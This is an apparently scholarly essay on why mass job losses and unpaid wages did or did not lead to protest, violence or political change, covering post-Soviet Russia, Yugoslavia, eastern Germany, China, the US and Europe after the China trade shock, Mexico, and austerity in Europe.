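Low opportunity cost did not make Russia's unpaid workers easy to mobilise. They gave up little by going on strike, since they were not being paid anyway. RFE/RL's *Why Don't Russians Rebel?* (1999) reported that in polls by the United States Information Agency, only 7 per cent of Russians said they had taken part in a political rally or demonstration, and 4 per cent that they had gone on strike. Most people thought that protest would achieve nothing.

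The American political scientist Debra Javeline argued that the problem was too complicated to protest about because it was unclear who was to blame. A mine might be unable to pay its workers because a power station had not paid for coal. The power station might be waiting for money from the government, which was short of cash because companies like the mine had not paid their taxes. Miners could reasonably blame the manager, the governor, the president, parliament or foreign lenders.

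Javeline (2003) tested part of this argument in *The Role of Blame in Collective Action*, using a 1998 survey of 2,026 Russian adults. People who blamed a specific culprit, or named someone who could solve the problem, had protested more than people who gave vague answers.

Her reasoning is partly that workers weigh what a strike might recover against its effort and risk. In an invented example, a strike against the right target has a 30 per cent chance of recovering four months' pay, so it is worth 1.2 months' pay on average. A worker who thinks three targets are equally likely to be the right one has only a 10 per cent chance of success against any one of them, which is worth 0.4 months' pay. If the effort and risk of striking are equal to half a month's pay, only the worker who is sure of the target has a reason to strike.

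In her book on the same research, *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003), Javeline criticised other explanations for contradicting each other. Some writers thought Russians were too poor to risk their jobs by protesting, while others thought undeclared work had made them too comfortable to bother. A belief that protest was useless doesn't explain everything either, since teachers kept striking even though closing a school put little pressure on the government and won them few concessions.

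Her evidence has two important limits. First, people may learn whom to blame by joining a protest, in which case blame is partly a result of activism. Second, she tested whether people who saw a clear culprit protested more, but not whether complicated grievances lead to less protest than simple ones. The untested claim is the one that would explain why Russia as a whole had so little protest.

Organisation also affected whether people protested. A union in the workplace more than doubled the likelihood of protest, according to the agency's polls. Javeline found that appeals from organisers most affected people who had no clear culprit in mind. Few Russians heard such appeals. Only 6 per cent of employed people said that a member of the Communist Party, the largest opposition party, had asked them to join a protest. The main trade union federation had inherited its property from the Soviet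 unions and depended on the government's goodwill to keep it.

Russian voters re-elected President Boris Yeltsin in 1996 despite the crisis. Richter (2006) notes in *Wage arrears and economic voting in Russia* that about half of workers were owed wages at the time. Yeltsin beat the Communist candidate by 54 per cent to 40, with strong support from most of the main television channels.

### The miners' blockades and the regional governors

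Some Russians did protest on a large scale. Official figures for 1997 record strikes at about 17,000 workplaces, most of them schools. In May 1998 unpaid coal miners blocked railways in the far north, the south and the Kuzbass, Siberia's main coalfield, cutting the Trans-Siberian line for more than a week. Deputy prime ministers flew out to promise them money. Miners blocked lines again in July, and a group camped outside the government building in Moscow until October, banging their helmets on the ground and demanding Yeltsin's resignation.

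The blockades resembled those in Argentina but did not produce a lasting movement like the piqueteros, perhaps because of what the protesters won. The Russian government tended to send cash to end a strike, and the wage debts built up again within months, RFE/RL reported. Back wages went through employers to individual workers, so protest groups had nothing to hand out, whereas the piqueteros had food and work-programme places.

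Russian strikes also depended on politicians. Robertson (2007), in *Strikes and Labor Organization in Hybrid Regimes*, studied how workers strike where unions exist to control them rather than represent them. Using Interior Ministry reports on strikes in the late 1990s, he found more strikes where hardship was greater and where regional governors were on bad terms with Moscow. A governor could tolerate or encourage a strike, then use it to demand federal money. In the Kuzbass, Governor Aman Tuleyev, a former rival of Yeltsin's, publicly took up the miners' demands.

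This is similar to Cutral Có, where a feud between local politicians helped start the roadblocks. Strikes became much rarer after Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and brought the governors under control, which supports Robertson's argument in *The Politics of Protest in Hybrid Regimes*. But by then the economy was growing quickly and firms were paying off their wage debts, so workers also had less reason to strike.

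### Why hardship produced patience

Russia was not unusual in this respect. In *The Political Economy of Protest and Patience*, Greskovits (1998) asked why Eastern Europeans protested less about market reforms than Latin Americans had a decade earlier, even though Eastern Europe's recession was longer and deeper than the Great Depression. He argued that communism had left few of the conditions for violent protest. Incomes were fairly equal, pensions and other welfare programmes still existed, and the capitals were not surrounded by huge shanty towns of poor young people. Trade unions were weak or tied to the new governments. Unhappy people could work in the informal economy or wait to vote the government out at the next election.

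On this account, people could be patient without approving, and voters in Poland, Hungary and elsewhere repeatedly removed governments. The result was what Greskovits called a low-level equilibrium between an incomplete democracy and an imperfect market economy.

In Romania, much depended on how organised workers were. Coal miners from the Jiu Valley rioted in Bucharest in September 1991 over pay and prices, and the prime minister, Petre Roman, lost office. The miners lived close together, worked in a few large mines and had experience of political violence from June 1990, when the authorities welcomed them to the capital to beat up opposition demonstrators. General features of communist societies can't explain why these miners behaved so differently from other Romanian workers.

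### Deaths and the dispute over privatisation

Far more Russians died early than took part in violent protest. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 4 million premature deaths in Russia between 1990 and 1995. Working-age men were worst affected, and many of the deaths were from heart disease, accidents and violence.

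Azarova and colleagues examined whether privatising state firms quickly had contributed to deaths. They chose 20 towns where one firm dominated employment. In ten of them, private owners had acquired at least 90 per cent of the firm's shares within two years, and in the other ten they had acquired less than half. The researchers matched the two groups on conditions before the reforms, such as death rates, population and the number of doctors. In 2014 and 2015, interviewers asked nearly 14,000 residents about their parents, siblings and partners, including when any had died.

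Between 1992 and 1998, 10.6 per cent of men aged 20 to 69 died in the fast-privatised towns, compared with 9.3 per cent in the others. The death rate was 17 per cent higher in the fast-privatised towns after adjusting for age, education and occupation (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 31), and 13 per cent higher after also adjusting for drinking, smoking, poverty and marital status. The two groups had shown no such difference between 1985 and 1991, which makes it less likely that the fast-privatised towns had always been unhealthier.

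Job loss doesn't seem to explain the gap. About 13 per cent of the men in each group of towns had been out of work in the 1990s. Their death rate was about 40 per cent higher than that of unskilled manual workers, but some of them were probably out of work because they were ill. Other possible explanations for the gap are stress, lower wages and the loss of clinics and other services run by the firm, but the study could not test them all. It also covers only 20 towns and relies on memories of events two decades earlier.

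The research followed a fierce dispute. In 2009 David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee reported that rapid mass privatisation raised deaths among working-age men across post-communist countries by about 13 per cent. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, found no such effect in Russian regions and little evidence that privatisation had raised unemployment, the suggested cause of the extra deaths.

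A letter to The Lancet, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), described three changes to the cross-country analysis: correcting how it classified countries, allowing a year or two for privatisation to affect deaths, and accounting for each country's long-term trend in mortality. Any one of these changes considerably weakened the link between privatisation and deaths, and any two removed it. Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) replied under the same title that critics had misrepresented basic mortality data. The later study of the 20 towns is better evidence than the original analysis, but it is not independent, because all three worked on it.

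Alcohol is the main rival explanation. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* links the rise in deaths to the end of a Soviet campaign that had cut drinking between 1985 and 1988. Some of the men the campaign saved may just have died a few years later. But alcohol was cheap at the same time as the economy collapsed, and losing work or status may have led men to drink more. In *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis*, Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues (2023) found that the loss of industrial jobs was associated with higher male mortality in both Russia and Hungary, partly through heavy drinking. Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs, but its social and economic policies offset much of the harm.

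### Moscow in 1993 and the Soviet wars

The worst political violence in Moscow was a fight over who should govern. On 21 September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved the parliament, which had opposed his economic reforms and his claims to greater power. This was unconstitutional, and many deputies refused to leave the building. On 3 October their armed supporters seized the mayor's office and attacked the main television centre. The next day the army shelled the parliament and arrested its leaders. The official death toll was about 150.

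Voters approved a new constitution in December that gave the president much more power. This was regime change as defined here, but workers did not cause it. Falling living standards had helped turn many deputies against Yeltsin, and some of the parliament's defenders were angry about poverty. But unemployment measured by surveys was only about 6 per cent, and most Russian factories stayed calm.

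The wars on the edges of the former Soviet Union were mainly about territory and control of new states. In Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-majority region of Azerbaijan, the conflict began in February 1988, when the regional council voted to join Armenia. The Soviet state still guaranteed everyone a job at that time, almost four years before it broke up. Later wars in Moldova, Georgia and Chechnya also began as disputes over whether a region could break away. In Tajikistan, rival regional and political groups fought for control of the government from 1992 to 1997.

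Lack of work may still have made it easier to recruit fighters. Chechnya and Tajikistan had many young men in the countryside without steady jobs, even in Soviet times. But so did Uzbekistan, which had no civil war. The available evidence does not show how many fighters were unemployed, or what they would have done if offered work.

### Did unemployment break up Yugoslavia?

The political scientist Susan Woodward made the strongest case for an economic cause in *Balkan Tragedy* and *Socialist Unemployment* (both 1995). Unlike the Soviet Union, communist Yugoslavia had open unemployment, which reached about 14 per cent in the mid-1980s. Slovenia, in the north, had almost full employment, while in Kosovo, in the south, perhaps half of the labour force was out of work.

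Woodward argued that unemployment helped break up Yugoslavia indirectly, rather than through an uprising of the unemployed. Yugoslavia had borrowed heavily abroad, and in the 1980s its lenders demanded austerity and a stronger central government that could control spending. Slovenia and Croatia, the richest republics, did not want to pay more to the poorer ones or give up control over their export earnings, so the dispute over economic policy became a dispute over the constitution. People who could no longer rely on a job or on public services turned to family and ethnic networks. Because public posts were shared out by nationality, people could easily see one group's job as another group's loss. When the fighting began, militias could recruit from a large pool of young men without work.

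The order of events fits a constitutional explanation at least as well. The 1974 constitution had given the republics wide powers, and President Tito, who had held the system together, died in 1980. From 1987 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević built his power on the complaints of Serbs in Kosovo, then ended the province's autonomy. In 1990 each republic held its own multi-party election, and nationalist parties won most of them. No countrywide election followed, so the Yugoslav government had no electoral mandate to oppose them.

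Unemployment is also a poor predictor of where war broke out. Slovenia had the lowest unemployment but was among the first republics to leave Yugoslavia, while Macedonia had some of the highest and left peacefully in 1991. The longest wars were in Croatia and Bosnia, which had large Serb minorities whose leaders wanted to stay joined to Serbia and had the Yugoslav army's support. The war in Bosnia killed about 100,000 people.

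The political scientist John Mueller argued that small bands of criminals, football hooligans and other violent men did much of the early killing in the Yugoslav wars, while most people tried to stay out of it. In Serbia, a large majority of Belgrade's reservists avoided the call-up in 1991, even though the economy was collapsing. This is evidence against the idea that hardship made ordinary men eager to fight, but unemployment may still have supplied the few men the militias needed.

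Woodward's argument therefore explains the collapse of the federal state more convincingly than the violence that followed. Austerity deepened the quarrel between the republics and weakened the only government that could have settled it. But other indebted countries went through similar austerity programmes in the 1980s without breaking up, and few of them were divided into republics with their own governments, borders and armed territorial forces.

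### Eastern Germany and attacks on foreigners

In eastern Germany people lost their jobs openly and fast. After the region adopted the West German mark in July 1990, its factories could not compete, and about a third of all jobs had disappeared by 1993. Unemployment rose from almost nothing to about 10 per cent in 1991 and 15 per cent in 1992. These rates did not capture all the job losses, because the government had put hundreds of thousands of people into early retirement, training and temporary public jobs. In the spring of 1991 about two million more were on short hours, many with no work at all.

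Unlike Russian workers who went unpaid, East Germans who lost their jobs received money regularly. Unemployment insurance replaced about two-thirds of their previous take-home pay, and western taxpayers paid most of the cost. In March 1991, tens of thousands of people in Leipzig and other cities demonstrated against job losses, but there was no workers' uprising, and no party hostile to democracy came close to power.

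The violence in eastern Germany was against foreigners. In September 1991 crowds in Hoyerswerda, a mining town in Saxony, attacked hostels for Vietnamese and Mozambican workers and for asylum seekers until the authorities bused the residents out. In August 1992 rioters in Rostock set fire to a building with more than 100 Vietnamese people inside. Thousands of onlookers gathered, many of them applauding, and the police withdrew. The residents escaped over the roof. Many of the foreign workers had come to work in East German factories and had lost their jobs even sooner than the Germans.

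Whether unemployment caused these attacks is disputed. In *A Statistical Analysis of Crime Against Foreigners in Unified Germany*, Krueger and Pischke (1997) used newspaper reports to count attacks in each county during the early 1990s. Attacks were more common in the east and rose with distance from the old border with the west. After accounting for whether a county was in the east, they found little relationship between attacks and unemployment or wages. In the east, counties with more foreigners had more attacks per resident but fewer per foreigner.

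The economists Armin Falk, Andreas Kuhn and Josef Zweimüller reached a different conclusion in *Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime* (2011). They used monthly police figures for each German state in the late 1990s and found more right-wing crime where and when unemployment was higher. They estimated that unemployment explained most of the gap in right-wing crime between east and west. The link was much stronger for non-violent offences, such as displaying Nazi symbols, than for violent ones.

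The two studies may contradict each other less than they seem to. Nearly every eastern county had high unemployment in the early 1990s, so Krueger and Pischke could not easily separate the effect of unemployment from that of other differences between east and west. The official unemployment figures they used also left out people on short hours or in temporary schemes. Falk and colleagues could follow each state over time, but states are large, and most offences in their data were not attacks on people. Neither study shows that the attackers were unemployed.

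Some of the deadliest attacks took place in the west. Arson killed three people of Turkish origin in Mölln in November 1992 and five in Solingen the following May. A national argument about the record number of asylum seekers peaked in those years and gave people in both parts of the country a group to blame.

### China's layoffs from state firms

China's leaders decided in 1997 to close, sell or shrink thousands of unprofitable state firms. According to official figures, these firms laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003, equal to roughly a quarter of the state workforce at the start. The official urban unemployment rate rose only from about 3 per cent to about 4. John Giles, Albert Park and Juwei Zhang applied the international definition of unemployment to survey data from five large cities, and estimated that the rate among permanent urban residents rose from 6 per cent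 in early 1996 to 11 per cent in September 2002.

The official unemployment rate missed most of the layoffs because it did not count workers classed as *xiagang*, or "off post". These workers had no work but kept a formal tie to their firm for up to three years. Re-employment centres paid them a small monthly allowance and covered their pension and health insurance contributions. The firm, the government and social insurance funds were supposed to share the cost, but poor cities and bankrupt firms often failed to pay their share. Other workers accepted buyouts, single payments based on years of service that ended the firm's obligations to them. Many families had also bought their flats cheaply from their employers, so they at least had somewhere to live.

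Both methods caused protests. At Daqing, China's most famous oilfield, more than 80,000 workers had accepted buyouts. They later found that pension and medical contributions were rising and that the company had stopped helping with winter heating. In March 2002 as many as 50,000 people gathered outside the company's offices and set up a committee independent of the official union. Paramilitary police moved into the city, and the protests faded over the following months.

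In Liaoyang, another north-eastern city, workers from a bankrupt ferro-alloy factory accused their managers and city officials of stealing its assets. They were also angry at a local leader who had reportedly said the city had no unemployed people. Unusually, workers from many other factories joined them, and tens of thousands protested that March. The authorities paid some of the money owed to the workers and prosecuted a former factory manager, but they also arrested the organisers. In 2003 a court sentenced Yao Fuxin to seven years in prison and Xiao Yunliang to four for subversion. Most of the protesters went unpunished.

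The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who interviewed workers in the north-east for *Against the Law* (2007), described most of these protests as "cellular", meaning that people from one factory protested about their own wages or pensions outside their own city hall. Beijing had made local governments responsible for both economic growth and looking after laid-off workers, so workers blamed local officials and appealed to the central government for help. Chinese workers thus often knew whom to blame, unlike most of the Russians in Javeline's survey, but their targets differed from city to city. Payments could settle a dispute at a single factory, and arrests made it dangerous for workers there to join with those at other factories.

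*The Chinese Worker after Socialism* (2009), by the political scientist William Hurst, puts more weight on regional differences. In the north-east, layoffs came early, local governments had little money, and many workers remembered the Mao era as a time when the state kept its promises. Shanghai had richer public finances, more new jobs and better-funded re-employment centres. Workers in the two places had different complaints and chances of finding work, which made a national movement unlikely even without arrests.

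It is hard to say how much of the calm was due to payments and how much to fear. China's economy was also growing by 7 to 9 per cent a year, so many younger workers found other work, often at lower pay and without benefits. There were still many protests. Police counted 8,700 "mass incidents" in 1993 and 58,000 in 2003, including protests by farmers and others. Retired workers, who had no jobs to lose, were especially active when their pensions stopped.

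## The China trade shock: slow losses in particular places

While China's state firms were laying off workers, its exporters were taking sales from factories in other countries. Chinese products rose from 0.6 to 4.6 per cent of American spending on goods between 1991 and 2007, with the fastest growth after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The resulting job losses in the United States were gradual and, for the country as a whole, small. But they were concentrated in particular places, and many of the workers there had not recovered by 2019. Voters in these places moved away from moderate politicians but did not riot.

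### How many jobs, and how fast

*The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) estimated that China's growing ability to export eliminated 548,000 US manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2000, and another 982,000 between 2000 and 2007. These losses explain about a fifth of the fall in manufacturing's share of the working-age population. A later paper by the same economists, *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (2025), puts the losses from 2000 to 2007 at 1.5 to 2 million, so the true number for those years could be twice the original estimate.

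Even the higher figure is small for a country with 194 million people of working age. American employers laid off or dismissed more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month of those years, though most of those workers soon found other jobs. The China shock therefore counts as a job-loss shock only locally. Even there, the losses were gradual across a whole region, but import competition often closed factories, so a single town could lose much of its work in a day.

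### Measuring a town's exposure

These totals come from comparing places. Autor and colleagues divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. They measured how exposed each zone was to Chinese imports as

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × growth in Chinese imports per American worker in that industry).

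Here is an invented example with two industries and two towns.

| | Furniture | Aircraft parts | Exposure per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in Chinese imports per American worker in the industry | $20,000 | $1,000 | |
| Share of jobs in town A | 10% | 5% | $2,050 |
| Share of jobs in town B | 1% | 14% | $340 |

Both towns have 15 per cent of their jobs in manufacturing, but town A is six times as exposed because its factories make furniture. In the main estimate, each extra $1,000 of exposure over a decade lowers manufacturing employment by about 0.6 per cent of the working-age population. The gap in exposure is $1,710, so town A would lose about 1,000 more manufacturing jobs than town B for every 100,000 people of working age.

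Imports can also rise because Americans want more of a product. If they start buying more furniture, American factories and Chinese exporters both sell more, and imports look harmless. Autor and colleagues used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries, such as Germany and Japan, to predict American imports and isolate the growth that came from China. They also used employment figures from ten years earlier, in case firms had already begun to cut jobs because they expected Chinese competition. These changes raised the estimated effect of $1,000 of exposure from 0.17 to 0.6 points.

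### The main objection to the method

Furniture towns might have declined even without Chinese competition, because they may have had older machines or less-educated workers than other towns. Autor and colleagues looked at the 1970s and 1980s and found that places later hurt by Chinese competition had not been losing manufacturing jobs faster than others. Their estimates also changed little when they accounted for the share of local jobs that computers could easily replace. They could not rule out that weak productivity growth in American factories led to some of the imports, but productivity in Chinese manufacturing was growing about twice as fast.

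Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel later showed that this type of design can work even if towns differ, provided there are many industries and Chinese growth hit them more or less at random. When they applied this reasoning to the American data, allowing places with a lot of manufacturing to follow a different trend in each decade, the estimated job loss fell by about half. Rodrigo Adão and two co-authors showed that the usual margins of error are too narrow, because other setbacks also hit towns with similar industries together.

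It is therefore fairly certain that places exposed to Chinese competition lost jobs because of it, but less certain how many. Estimating the national total also requires assuming that other places did not gain jobs as a result, which a comparison between places can't test.

### Places recovered but many workers did not

Autor and colleagues' 2013 study compared a commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2007, the more exposed zone lost an extra 4.5 per cent of its manufacturing workers. The share of people in work fell by 0.8 percentage points more and average weekly earnings fell by 0.8 per cent more, but few people moved away.

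Government payments replaced part of the lost income, but mostly not through Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme designed to give temporary help to workers who lose their jobs because of imports. In exposed zones, disability insurance payments rose by more than thirty times as much as payments from that programme. Most people who start receiving disability insurance keep it until they retire or die, so it provided a lasting income but also took many of them out of the labour force for good.

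*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) combined employers' records with census data to follow individual workers up to 2019 and find out whether they had recovered along with the places where they lived. By 2013, exposed places had gained enough jobs in shops, schools, restaurants and health care to make up for the lost factory jobs. But about two-thirds of the overall growth in jobs was in the lowest-paid third, and the population grew faster than employment, so the share of people in work stayed low.

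Most of the new jobs went to people new to the local workforce, many of them immigrants or Hispanic Americans who had been children in 2000. Women gained far more of the jobs than men. Relatively few of the original factory workers moved into other industries. Most stayed in manufacturing until they retired, and their wages grew more slowly. Some stopped working. The original workers also became less likely to leave the area than similar workers elsewhere, a change that came entirely from white men.

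More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never entered the sector. They missed the chance of manufacturing work without losing a job, so, like the Russian workers who left their firms one at a time, they had no single decision to protest against.

Chinese competition affected jobs differently in some other rich countries. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs because they also sold much more to China. In Japan, areas with large import growth gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy cheaper parts.

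### Drug deaths

In October 2000 the United States made its low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Until then Congress could have let them rise to more than 30 per cent on average, which made it risky for companies to move production to China. The threatened increase was much larger for some industries than for others. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, Pierce and Schott (2020) used these differences to study whether the policy change affected deaths.

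Fatal drug overdoses rose more in counties more exposed to the change, specifically among white people. Trends in these counties had not differed beforehand, and state laws on the supply of opioids did not explain the result. As overdoses rose, the job market worsened and disability insurance claims increased. County figures can't show whether the people who died had lost jobs, but they suggest that some of the harm was private, as in Russia and South Korea.

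### Votes in the United States

Autor, Dorn and colleagues asked in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) whether Chinese competition had helped push American politics towards the extremes. The next table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure to that competition with one at the 25th. The confidence intervals are calculated from the paper's estimates.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed place (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
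|---|---|---|---|
| Turnout in elections to Congress | 2002–2010 | +2.6 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| Republican share of the vote for Congress | 2002–2010 | −0.5 | −6.3 to 5.2 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to Congress | 2002–2010 | +11.8 | 0.2 to 23.4 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | 2002–2016 | +13.2 | −2 to 28 |
| Republican share of the vote for president | 2000–2016 | +1.0 | 0 to 2.0 |

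Republicans became more likely to win seats, although their overall share of the vote did not rise. They seem to have gained votes in competitive districts and lost them in safe ones, though these estimates are imprecise. The higher turnout fits Burden and Wichowsky's earlier finding that more people vote in American counties with high unemployment.

The trade shock favoured conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority, but raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by about 21 percentage points in counties without one. Moderate Democrats were the main losers in both. Neither group that gained was an anti-system party, so this was a milder change than the rise of fascist parties between the wars. Autor and colleagues describe their evidence as strong but not definitive, which seems right because many of the confidence intervals reach or nearly reach zero.

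The effect on who won seats in Congress first appeared in 2010, about a decade after imports began their steepest rise. This fits the interwar evidence that extremists gain from several bad years rather than one. But the 2010 election was also the first for Congress after the worst of the Great Recession, and the recession may have led people to vote on a grievance they already had.

### Votes in western Europe

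European evidence helps with this problem because it ends before the recession. *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) covers 76 parliamentary elections in 15 countries between 1988 and 2007, when China's share of manufactured imports rose from about 1 to 7 per cent. It measures each region's exposure in much the same way, and uses Chinese sales to the United States to isolate the import growth caused by changes in China.

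Regions hit harder by Chinese imports moved to the right and gave more votes to nationalist and radical-right parties. The shift was about as strong among service workers and public employees, whose jobs Chinese goods did not directly threaten. Many people were apparently reacting to their region's decline rather than to losing their own jobs.

Such voters chose parties of the right even though many of those parties wanted lower taxes and a smaller welfare state. Colantone and Stanig argue that governments after the Second World War had won support for free trade by promising to compensate people who lost from it. That promise became harder to believe once companies could easily move to countries with lower taxes, and tariffs looked like a more reliable form of protection. Margalit's surveys seem to conflict with this, because Americans who had just lost jobs wanted more welfare spending.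 The difference may be that most voters in a declining region still have a job.

Tariffs can win votes even if they don't restore jobs. According to Autor and colleagues, the tariffs that President Donald Trump imposed in 2018 and 2019 did not produce the promised growth in manufacturing jobs. Voters in the places the tariffs protected nevertheless became more likely to support Trump in 2020.

### Why small losses mattered, and why nobody rioted

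Trump won the presidency in 2016 by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, each by less than a percentage point. Autor and colleagues calculate that Hillary Clinton would have won all three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. They assume that trade affected the election only through the local vote.

Concentrated job losses have more political effect if they fall in places where elections are close, as many of the American losses did. Concentration alone does not necessarily increase their effect. Suppose that a shock changes the votes of 0.5 per cent of a country's voters. If those voters are spread evenly over 100 equal districts, the vote in each district moves by half a point. If they all live in ten of the districts, the vote in those ten moves by five points. The larger shift can overturn bigger majorities but in fewer places, so the expected number of seats that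 change hands may be the same.

When job losses are concentrated in one place, they also affect people who keep their jobs. As factories close, tax revenue and house prices fall while more residents depend on government payments, and groups may compete for what is left. In exposed places, these problems lasted long enough to affect several elections in a row.

None of these studies tested for riots, so explanations for their absence are partly guesswork. Factories closed at different times in different towns, and most workers in exposed industries kept their jobs. Disability payments gave some of those who lost their jobs a steady income. Voters blamed people in Beijing, Washington or a distant head office, so a local crowd had no obvious target, but it was easy to vote for a candidate who promised tariffs. The best-known American riots of the period, such as those in Ferguson in 2014 and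 Baltimore in 2015, followed the deaths of black men at the hands of the police.

### Economic and cultural causes of populism

Scholars still disagree about whether economic or cultural change started the recent rise of populist parties, which claim to defend ordinary people against a corrupt elite. Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism* (2025) calls this a central dispute. Some scholars point to trade, automation and financial crises, while others think immigration and changing social values matter more.

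Margalit (2019), in *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, argues that economic insecurity explains only a modest share of support for populists, and that economic explanations overstate its role. Voters' worries about immigration have little to do with how immigration affects their own finances. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because people who dislike social change may become gloomier about the economy.

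This disagreement is partly about whether to explain the populist vote as a whole or the outcome of an election, a distinction Margalit draws in *Economic causes of populism*. Studies that find an economic effect often attribute about a third of recent populist gains to it. If a party rises from 10 to 16 per cent of the vote and economic shocks caused a third of the rise, they added 2 points. That is only an eighth of the party's support, but it may be enough to change who governs.

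Economic and cultural causes can also be steps in a single process. Hays, Lim and Spoon (2019) found that import shocks in western Europe increased support for far-right parties by making people more hostile to immigrants, and found no sign that the shocks worked through worries about the economy. They consider the division between economic and cultural explanations artificial. In the United States, immigrants arrived in places exposed to import competition after the factory jobs had gone, so residents experienced both changes together. The failure of the Danatbank in Germany also combined an economic loss with an existing prejudice.

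The reverse causation Margalit describes is a serious problem for surveys that ask people how insecure they feel. It is much less of a problem for the trade studies, because the cultural views of a furniture-making town did not cause China's furniture exports to grow. These studies show that economic shocks can change how people vote, but they can't show that most populist voters had an economic motive.

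### Job losses and drug killings in Mexico

Mexican factories sell much of what they make to the United States, where they compete with Chinese exporters. In *The Violent Consequences of Trade-Induced Worker Displacement in Mexico*, Dell, Feigenberg and Teshima (2018) studied whether job losses from this competition led to more violence. They compared 520 urban municipalities between 2007 and 2010, predicting each one's job losses from its mix of industries and the growth of Chinese exports to the United States. Drug-related killings there rose from about 6,000 to more than 20,000 a year over that period.

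The next table shows the effect of losing factory jobs equal to about 5 per cent of the non-farm workforce.

| Municipalities | Number | Extra drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 520 | 5.4 | −0.9 to 11.8 |
| No trafficking group or drug gang at the start | 144 | −0.4 | −2.5 to 1.7 |
| A major trafficking group | 293 | 30.1 | 2.7 to 57.5 |

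Job losses had no detectable effect on killings in municipalities where no drug group was active, but a large effect where a major group was present. The figure of 30 for municipalities with a major group is very rough, because Chinese competition predicted job losses less well there. The effect also appeared larger when the lost jobs were the kind held by young men with little schooling. Over the longer period from 1998 to 2013, killings of all kinds also rose more where factories had cut more jobs.

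The laid-off workers did not necessarily do the killing. Trafficking groups need many lookouts to watch for police and rivals, and can't easily bring them in from elsewhere because lookouts have to know the area. To use invented numbers, a group with 300 lookouts would save $360,000 a year if layoffs cut their monthly pay from $400 to $300. That would make the local smuggling route more profitable and give rivals more reason to fight for it. In the Mexican data, most victims were traffickers killed by other traffickers. Cocaine seizures also rose where jobs disappeared, which suggests that more cocaine was passing through.

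Dell and colleagues found little support for other explanations. Violence had not been following an unusual trend in the places that lost jobs after 2007, at least over the previous fifteen years. Mayors there were no more likely to be replaced by someone from a rival party, who might have cracked down on trafficking and provoked more fighting. If the cause had been unemployed people buying more drugs, violence should also have risen where no major trafficking group was present.

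Trade can increase drug violence without any job losses. Hornung, Hidalgo and Selaya found in *NAFTA and Drug-Related Violence in Mexico* that killings rose by about a quarter along likely smuggling routes after the North American Free Trade Agreement opened the border to more trade in 1994. Changes in what workers could earn legally did not explain the increase. The more open border made smuggling more profitable, so gangs had more to fight over. This is the rapacity effect in Dal Bó and Dal Bó's model.

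Most drug killings are not political violence, since the groups fight for money. But the Mexican evidence suggests that an organisation can turn lost jobs into violence if it is already present, can pay people and has work for those with no special skills. Colombia's paramilitaries also paid their fighters. Most American factory towns had no comparable organisation. They also had better-funded police and more generous government payments than Mexican cities, so comparing the two countries can't show how much the absence of such organisations mattered. Comparing places within Mexico is more informative, although trafficking groups chose where to operate, and the places they chose may already have had weaker policing.

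## Relief, spending cuts and repression

Differences in government payments and policing may partly explain why American factory towns stayed calm while violence rose in some Mexican cities that lost similar jobs. Governments can change both after mass job losses, so two countries with equal losses could face very different risks of violence. But governments also respond to slumps and unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether their decisions caused later changes in violence.

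### Spending cuts and unrest in Europe

Ponticelli and Voth, in *Austerity and anarchy*, studied 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008 to test whether budget cuts lead to unrest. They used counts of incidents reported in the New York Times: riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations of about 100 people or more, general strikes of at least 1,000 workers, political assassinations, and attempts to overthrow the government or break away from it. Countries averaged 1.5 incidents a year, and the highest total was 38, in Italy in 1947. Adding up the incidents gives a small march the same weight as a coup, which is the kind of practice Tilly criticised. However, riots, demonstrations and strikes account for most of the results.

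Countries averaged under 1.4 incidents in years when government spending rose as a share of national output. Small cuts made no difference. The average was 2.7 when governments cut spending by more than 3 per cent of output, and about 4 when the cuts were 5 per cent or more. Tax rises had no reliable effect.

Some of the largest cuts probably came just after the world wars, when armies demobilised and unrest was high for other reasons. Ponticelli and Voth therefore also compared each country with itself over time and removed changes common to all of Europe in a given year. The link was then weaker, and a cut of 2.5 per cent of output was associated with 0.16 extra incidents per 10 million people, about a fifth of the average. The next table gives the yearly number of incidents per 10 million people that their estimates predict.

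| Spending cut (share of output) | Output falls by 2% | Output falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Deep cuts add far more incidents than a deep slump does, but the gap is smaller in some of the other estimates. When Ponticelli and Voth separated short-run swings in output from the long-run trend, a one-point short-run fall in output had more than half the effect of a one-point spending cut, and in data since 1970 the two effects were almost equal. They could include changes in unemployment only from 1970, and found no detectable effect after controlling for output. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as that of cuts.

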